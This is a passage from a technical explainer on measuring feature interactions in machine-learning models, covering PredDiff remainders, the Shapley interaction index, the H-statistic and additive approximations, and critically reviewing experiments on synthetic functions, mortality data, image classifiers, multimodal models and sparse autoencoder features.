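With two groups, the fixed and averaged remainders have the same size and opposite signs. With three groups, this is no longer true of the pairs. The remainder for Y and Z is −12 with w at its observed value but 6 with W averaged out, because the two versions measure the pair in different contexts. The three-way remainder is 6 in both versions. Under product replacement, the highest-order term has the same sign in both versions when the number of groups is odd and opposite signs when it is even.

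For k groups there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms: 15 for four groups and 1,023 for ten. (The 2022 PredDiff paper gives the total as 2ᴺ for N groups, which is one too many unless the constant counts as a term.) The number of queries grows at the same rate. With N draws, two groups require 3N + 1 queries and three require 7N + 1. Blücher and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may also be numerically unreliable, which is plausible because each is a sum of many noisy averages with alternating signs. The analyst can stop after the pairs, but the terms may then add up to less than the joint relevance. In the example, they would add up to 6 instead of 12.

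### From one prediction to the whole model

Often the question is whether a model combines two groups at all, rather than whether it did so for one patient. Averaging the remainder D over many cases can hide an interaction, because positive and negative values can cancel. If Y and Z are independent given x, the average is zero for every model, additive or not, because D is then the functional ANOVA interaction term, which averages zero over the cases with a given x. For OR, for example, two values of 1/4 cancel two of −1/4.

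If the groups are dependent, the average of D is generally not zero, but it's still a poor measure of interaction. It equals the average prediction over realistic pairs minus the average over pairs drawn independently. For f = yz, where both inputs are −1 or 1 and average zero, this is the correlation between Y and Z. The same model would seem to have a strong interaction in one population and none in another.

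Blücher and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute remainders over a test set. For binary features, Harris and colleagues keep a sign by leaving a value unchanged if all the features in the set are present and reversing its sign otherwise, before averaging. They apply this to a set's joint contribution, but it also works for remainders. For AND, OR and XOR with equally likely inputs, the adjusted averages of D are 1/8, −1/8 and −1/4, so the sign distinguishes reinforcement in AND from overlap in OR.

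Another option is to average the squared remainders, D². If Y and Z are independent given x, this average is the smallest mean squared error possible when approximating f with a function of the form g(x, y) + h(x, z). It is zero only if the model is additive between the two groups, except on inputs with zero probability. If all the features are independent, it also equals the sum of the variances of all functional ANOVA terms that involve both groups, a sum that statisticians call the superset measure. For f = xyz with variances of 1, it is 1, the entire variance of the model.

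The mean square gives more weight to rare, large interactions than the mean absolute value does. Suppose one pair of features has interaction effects of size 10 in 1% of patients and none in the rest, while another has effects of size 0.1 in everyone. The mean absolute remainder is 0.1 for both pairs, but the mean square is 1 for the rare interaction and 0.01 for the common one. A hospital looking for dangerous drug combinations should prefer the mean square.

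Sampling noise inflates both measures, because an error in either direction adds to an absolute value or a square. If the true remainder for a patient is zero and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.75, its absolute value averages 0.6. Sharing draws prevents this only for additive models, whose estimates are then exactly zero. The analyst can correct the squared measure by subtracting the squared standard error of each estimate from its square.

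### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic is an older measure for the whole model. Let F_YZ(y, z) be the average prediction when only y and z are known, and F_Y(y) and F_Z(z) the averages when only one of them is known. The statistic is a ratio of variances over the data:

H = Var[F_YZ − F_Y − F_Z] / Var[F_YZ]

Some papers call this ratio H² and report its square root. The numerator is the variance of D with X averaged out, so H is based on the pure interaction with marginal draws. For y + z + 2yz, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so H is 2/3. For OR, H is 1/3.

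H is zero if the model is additive between Y and Z after X is averaged out, which is a weaker condition than additivity of the full model. For the model y + z + xyz, the last term averages to zero over X, so H is 0 even though Y and Z interact whenever x is not zero. The mean of D² with X observed is 1, so it detects the interaction.

The ratio is also unreliable when its denominator is small. In 10x + 0.01yz, the interaction contributes a millionth of the model's variance, but H for Y and Z is 1 because they have no other effect. That value is correct, because H describes only the part of the model that uses Y and Z, but ranking pairs by H would put this pair at the top.

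For f = xyz, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, so H is undefined. A finite sample will still produce a number. Suppose x averages 0.05 in the sample instead of 0, xz averages 0.1 and xy averages 0. The estimates of F_YZ, F_Y and F_Z are then 0.05yz, 0.1y and 0. If y, z and yz still have variances of 1 and are uncorrelated, H is (0.0025 + 0.01)/0.0025 = 5, although a share of variance can't exceed 1. The remedy is to report the numerator as well, or to divide it by the variance of the whole model.

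### The best additive approximation

An analyst can also measure all interactions at once by asking how well a sum of one-feature functions reproduces the model. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction as one feature changes and the others are drawn from the data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if all the features are independent, the average prediction plus the sum of these curves, each shifted to average zero, is the additive function with the smallest mean squared error. They call this function f_add and define the additive share of the model's variance as

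R²_add = 1 − E[(f − f_add)²] / Var(f)

The proof extends the functional ANOVA argument from two groups to any number of single features, with the curves as the main effects. The curves' share of the variance is 1/3 for y + z + 2yz and 0 for xyz. In the first model, someone who sees only the two curves misses two thirds of the variance, and better curves would not help. The share doesn't show which features interact, so the analyst still needs a measure for pairs.

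Selbæk and Hammer say that the core of this result was already known. Their paper mainly adds results on dependent features, for which the sum of the curves may no longer be the best additive function. Suppose Y and Z are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For f = yz, both curves are flat and R²_add is 0. But y and z are usually nearly equal, so yz is close to the average of y² and z², and the best additive function captures 95% of the variance. R²_add can even be negative. For f = (y − z)², which might penalize disagreement between two measurements, it is 0.5 if the features are independent and −19.5 at a correlation of 0.8. The sum of the curves then varies far more than the model, because it includes y² and z² but leaves out the term −2yz that would offset them. Other additive explanations of dependent data can therefore exceed R²_add, and another explanation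 method did so in 48% of Selbæk and Hammer's comparisons on real data.

They suggest a simple check for such dependence. If the features are independent, multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient can't improve the approximation, because the best coefficients are all 1. If fitted coefficients do improve it on held-out data, the features are probably dependent. Noisy or coarse curves can also cause an improvement, and the analyst has to calibrate the check for each type of model.

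The check works for (y − z)², where fitting raises the share from −19.5 to about 0.01. It fails for yz because the curves are flat, so rescaling them changes nothing. A lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the features are independent, or that the variance missing from the curves is all due to interactions.

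## What experiments show

A researcher can test an interaction measure against a known answer by writing the function f herself and working out its interactions by hand. Nobody knows the correct interactions for a model trained on medical records or photographs. Experiments on such a model can show how many queries a measure needs, how much its results depend on the replacement distribution, and whether they agree with another measure's. They can't show that the results are correct, because two measures can agree and both be wrong.

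### A function with one interaction

For their main test with a known answer, Blücher and colleagues drew four independent features, a, b, c and d, from normal distributions with a mean of zero and generated outcomes from

f = a² + 3b + sin(πc) − d³/2 + 2 sgn(a)|b|

Only the last term combines two features. The experiment used 200 draws from the true feature distribution and a random forest trained on 3,600 samples. The relevance of c followed a sine wave, and that of d a cubic curve. The relevance of b split into the two branches described earlier, and the averaged relevance of a jumped at zero, as expected. A colour map of the averaged remainder for a and b showed the dependence on |b| and the change of sign at a = 0. A neural network and a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve through the training data, gave similar results.

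The interaction was easier to detect than its effect on a single feature. In the 2021 version of this test, Blücher and colleagues needed many draws to separate the two branches of b, but the interaction map was already clear with five. This is because sharing draws cancels the noise from the term 3b in the remainder but not in the relevance of b.

The comparison was visual, and its reference, 2 sgn(a)|b|, was slightly wrong because part of this term is an effect of a alone. The colour map confirms the general pattern, but a stricter test would have removed that part and reported the numerical error against the remainder. It would also have used f itself instead of a random forest that only approximates f, because an error in the map could come from either the forest or the measure.

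### Correlated features

Blücher and colleagues used f itself when they repeated the test with a correlation of 0.7 between the features. The PredDiff plots kept their shapes but became flatter. If every pair of features has this correlation, the other three features predict b fairly well, so the typical size of the relevance from the term 3b falls from 3 to about 1.9.

The Shapley plots for c and d tilted, and the Shapley interaction index no longer showed the true interaction clearly. This is probably the effect of conditional averages discussed earlier. Knowing only that c = 1 raises the expected value of 3b by 2.1, more than the sine term can contribute.

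If two features are perfectly correlated, PredDiff gives each a relevance of zero, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. Any nonzero relevance from PredDiff must come from the model, so Blücher and colleagues take this behavior as a sign that PredDiff is more reliable. But a relevance of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

### Finding hidden pairs

Blücher and colleagues also ran a test with numerical scores. They generated 25 normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.3 and defined a function that sums the squares of 10 features, 20 products of two of those 10, and a little noise. They then tested how well PredDiff and Shapley methods identified the 10 features and the 20 pairs, based on the absolute size of the methods' scores in 200 samples.

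The table gives two measures of success, AUC and average precision. AUC is the chance that a relevant item gets a higher score than an irrelevant one. Average precision is high when few irrelevant items rank above the relevant ones. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and an average precision roughly equal to the share of relevant items, which is 10 out of 25 for features and 20 out of 300 for pairs.

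| | PredDiff, 10 calls | Shapley, 10 calls | PredDiff, 600 calls | Shapley, 600 calls | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, AUC | 0.915 | 0.567 | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.5 |
| Features, average precision | 0.910 | 0.473 | 0.918 | 0.755 | 0.40 |
| Pairs, AUC | 0.726 | 0.496 | 0.717 | 0.564 | 0.5 |
| Pairs, average precision | 0.279 | 0.066 | 0.311 | 0.087 | 0.07 |

PredDiff did better in every comparison. For pairs, the sampled Shapley index did no better than chance with 10 model calls and slightly better with 600. Each four-corner difference takes four calls, so 10 calls cover only two complete differences, each in a different context.

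PredDiff's own results for pairs are modest, however. Even with 600 calls, it scored an irrelevant pair above a relevant one in 28% of comparisons. More calls hardly helped, so sampling noise is probably not the main cause. Part of the problem may be that the test counts a product as relevant in every sample. If one of the product's two features is close to its average under replacement, the correct remainder for that sample is close to zero, and the test counts a correct result as a miss.

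PredDiff recovers the relevant single features with an AUC of 0.925, in a model that is not additive because it contains 20 products. Blücher and colleagues incorrectly describe the recovery as perfect and explain it by saying that the model is additive.

### How quickly the results settle

Blücher and colleagues compared how many model calls each method needs, using 50 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each method, they computed a reference heatmap with 1,200 calls and measured its cosine similarity to heatmaps computed with fewer calls. Cosine similarity is 1 if two heatmaps have the same pattern. PredDiff reached a similarity close to 1 with 50 calls or fewer, for both relevances and interactions. The Shapley heatmaps had not fully converged at 600 calls.

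This is good evidence that PredDiff is less noisy for a given number of calls. The comparison doesn't measure correctness, because each method had its own reference. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would therefore get a perfect score of 1 with a single call.

The test may also make the Shapley values look noisier than they are, because their reference is noisy too. If the noise in a heatmap were as strong as the signal at 600 calls, the heatmap would have a similarity of 0.71 to the true one, but only 0.58 to an independent reference with 1,200 calls. The interaction test may have favoured PredDiff, because it measured every interaction with the patch that had the highest PredDiff relevance.

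### Mortality risk

The true interactions in the NHANES mortality data are unknown. Blücher and colleagues ranked the features by their mean absolute relevance over the test set and measured the interactions among the top five. In a random forest, the largest interaction was between age and systolic blood pressure, followed by that between age and sex.

They repeated the analysis with three replacement methods and with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The results depended more on the model than on the replacement method:

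| Model | Replacement values | Top three features | Two largest interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Training cases weighted by similarity | Age, blood pressure, sex | Age and blood pressure; age and sex |
| Random forest | Random training cases | Age, blood pressure, sex | Age and blood pressure; age and sex |
| Random forest | Predictions from the other features | Age, sex, blood pressure | Age and sex; age and blood pressure |
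| Boosted trees | Any of the three | Age, sex, white blood cells | Age and sex; age and white blood cells |

Blood pressure was not among the five most important features of the boosted trees, so the pair with the largest interaction in the random forest was not tested there. Only the 10 pairs formed by those five features were tested, out of 3,081 possible pairs among all 79 features. The table therefore can't show whether the boosted trees lacked this interaction.

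Blücher and colleagues found that their PredDiff results for the random forest broadly agreed with an earlier SHAP analysis of the same data, apart from the order of sex and blood pressure. But the earlier analysis explained boosted trees, and when they applied PredDiff to boosted trees too, the agreement got worse. They note this but leave it to future work. The 2022 paper repeats the claim of agreement but reports only the random forest. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the measure. It could reflect a real pattern in the population that several models have learned, but a doctor shouldn't take the random forest's ranking as a general fact about mortality.

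### Digits and birds

Blücher and colleagues examined a digit classifier with 97.8% accuracy. For an image of a five, the most relevant patch was an empty area, which interacted strongly with the corner of the pen stroke around it. They conclude that the network uses the two patches together, because a corner next to an open space is typical of a five.

In 2021 Blücher and colleagues had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a network of the same design. Most of the interactions were negative, which under that paper's sign convention means that patches can substitute for each other. They concluded that the network mostly averages patches that each predict the digit well on their own.

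Neither conclusion is secure, because the log ratio can leave a nonzero remainder even when the evidence does not interact, as it did for the two blood markers. The markers' interaction is negative under the 2021 sign convention, like most of the digit interactions.

Replacing features using a neural network that fills in realistic strokes gave sharper interaction maps than using random training images, and it removed some of the interactions with the background. The strongest patches were the same with both methods.

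PredDiff and Shapley heatmaps also looked similar. Where their relevances differed, PredDiff's interaction effects partly accounted for the difference. We would expect this from the formulas, since with only two groups the Shapley value differs from the fixed relevance by half the interaction. The similarity is a useful check on the code but not independent confirmation.

To show that the method works on larger images, Blücher and colleagues applied it to a network that recognizes bird species. In five randomly chosen photographs, the largest interactions were between the patches that were most relevant individually, while randomly chosen patches interacted little with the rest. Replacing patches with pieces of training images instead of colours from the same photograph gave mostly similar results. They conclude that the classifier uses different parts of the image jointly.

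This pattern could also arise without any interaction as PredDiff defines it. If the two blood markers are less informative, each high in 60% of infected and 40% of healthy patients instead of 80% and 20%, their remainder falls from 0.14 to 0.04 bits. Some patches could therefore have larger remainders simply because they are more informative. Testing a classifier known to combine independent evidence would show how large this effect is.

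### Text and images

Models that combine text and images have two obvious groups of features. In *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-Modal Interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) proposed a way to remove the interaction between them. They run the model on every combination of a text and an image from a test set. For each original pair, they then add the text's average score over all images to the image's average score over all texts, and subtract the overall average. The result is the additive part of functional ANOVA, with the texts and images in the test set as replacement values.

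On seven classification tasks, the additive version of the model was often about as accurate as the full model, even when the full model outperformed simpler ones. This suggests that the full model's advantage often came from better use of the text and the image separately.

Accuracy is a coarse test of interaction, however. If removing the interaction lowers the score of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the remainder is large but the classification doesn't change. Many of the combinations also pair a text with an unrelated image, so the averages depend on how the model handles inputs it would rarely see.

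### Features inside language models

The inputs of an interaction measure can also be quantities inside a model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features to explain or change what the model does, and often assume that their effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this assumption in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

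In one experiment, researchers selected the 16 most active features at one layer for each prompt and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. They removed a feature by setting its contribution to zero, so the replacement distribution is a single reference value. They measured one number after each removal, such as how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted an additive model to 256 of them, and tested it on the other 128.

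The main result is the share of the variation across subsets that the additive model does not explain. The first test used artificial functions for which this share was known. When interactions accounted for 10%, 30% or 50% of the variation, the method returned those values, and for additive functions it returned almost zero.

They then studied three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six tasks, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. With 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and task, the median unexplained share of variance ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% at the main layers, so individual effects explained most of the variation. However, these shares correspond to typical errors of 12% to 29% of the standard deviation across subsets.

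The share was usually larger at earlier layers, where more of the network remains to process the change. For name copying in Mistral-7B, it was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share instead rose from 20.0% at layer 8 to 25.6% at layer 27.

How an analyst divides the activity into features also affects whether effects add. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total, the unexplained share was higher in all 18 combinations of model and task. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.2% to 12.0% for verb agreement, but only from 6.5% to 6.6% for comparing numbers. This supports using sparse autoencoder features as units, though it doesn't show that they are the best possible ones.

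Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from having more terms.

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour. They took 16 published adjustments for Llama-3.1 8B, each of which adds a feature at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. An analyst who chose a combination by adding up the individual effects could easily choose a poor one. Some interaction is expected because later layers also process the changes made at earlier ones.

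These percentages depend on the experiment. Halving the size of each removal reduced the unexplained share in eight of nine cases. The estimates also include errors from fitting the additive model to a limited sample. All three language models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Interactions that the data do not contain

Gijsen and colleagues tested how well their generative models predict the outcome of an experiment under conditions missing from the training data. In one test with a known answer, a simulator produced the light signal of a wearable pulse sensor for different amounts of melanin and blood in the skin. The team separated the interaction between melanin and blood from the additive part of the signal and could reduce that interaction to any strength, including zero.

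Models trained on purely additive data still predicted interactions. When the data lacked conditions with both low melanin and low blood volume, the false interaction was at least 19% as large as the simulator's original one. When the data lacked conditions with both high melanin and high blood volume, it was at least 8% as large. The original interaction is only 5.6% as large as the total effect, so these errors would be easy to miss in the overall signal.

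PredDiff should report such an interaction because it measures the model, but a scientist would be wrong to treat the result as a finding about skin. To check whether the interaction exists in skin, she would need measured outcomes for all four combinations of values for the two feature groups.

Three further tests used measured or computed data on yeast growth under pairs of drugs, the activity of cells with two altered genes, and the shapes of molecules with two chemical changes. In the table, a model that predicted no effect would have a total error of 1, and a model that predicted no interaction would have an interaction error of 1.

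| Conditions missing from training | Total error | Interaction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse signal, low values, a quarter of the grid | 0.104 | 0.798 |
| Pulse signal, low values, three quarters | 0.165 | 0.992 |
| Pulse signal, high values, a quarter | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| Pulse signal, high values, three quarters | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| Drug doses, blocks of 2 × 2 | 0.045 | 0.216 |
| Drug doses, blocks of 3 × 3 | 0.057 | 0.300 |
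| Gene pairs, both genes seen in other pairs | 0.582 | 0.919 |
| Gene pairs, at least one gene not seen in any pair | 0.561 | 1.052 |
| Molecules, similar ones in training | 0.436 | 0.704 |
| Molecules, no similar ones in training | 0.513 | 0.828 |

In the second row, the model predicts the signal fairly well, but its prediction of the interaction is hardly better than assuming there is none, so the total error can be very misleading. For gene pairs that include a gene not seen in any other pair, assuming no interaction would have been slightly better than using the model's prediction. Drug interactions were easier to predict because the training data included nearby doses of the same two drugs.

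Gijsen and colleagues found that a simple rule fitted to the observed conditions remained accurate in the high corner of the pulse grid but failed in the low corner, which lies near a physical boundary. Both corners are equally far from the training data, so distance doesn't explain the difference.

Even in the high corner, the model's success depended on the quantity of interest. It recovered almost all of the interaction in the raw signal. When Gijsen and colleagues converted the signal into the height of the pulse relative to its average level, a standard medical measure, the model recovered only half of the interaction and added a false pattern 1.9 times as large as the true interaction.
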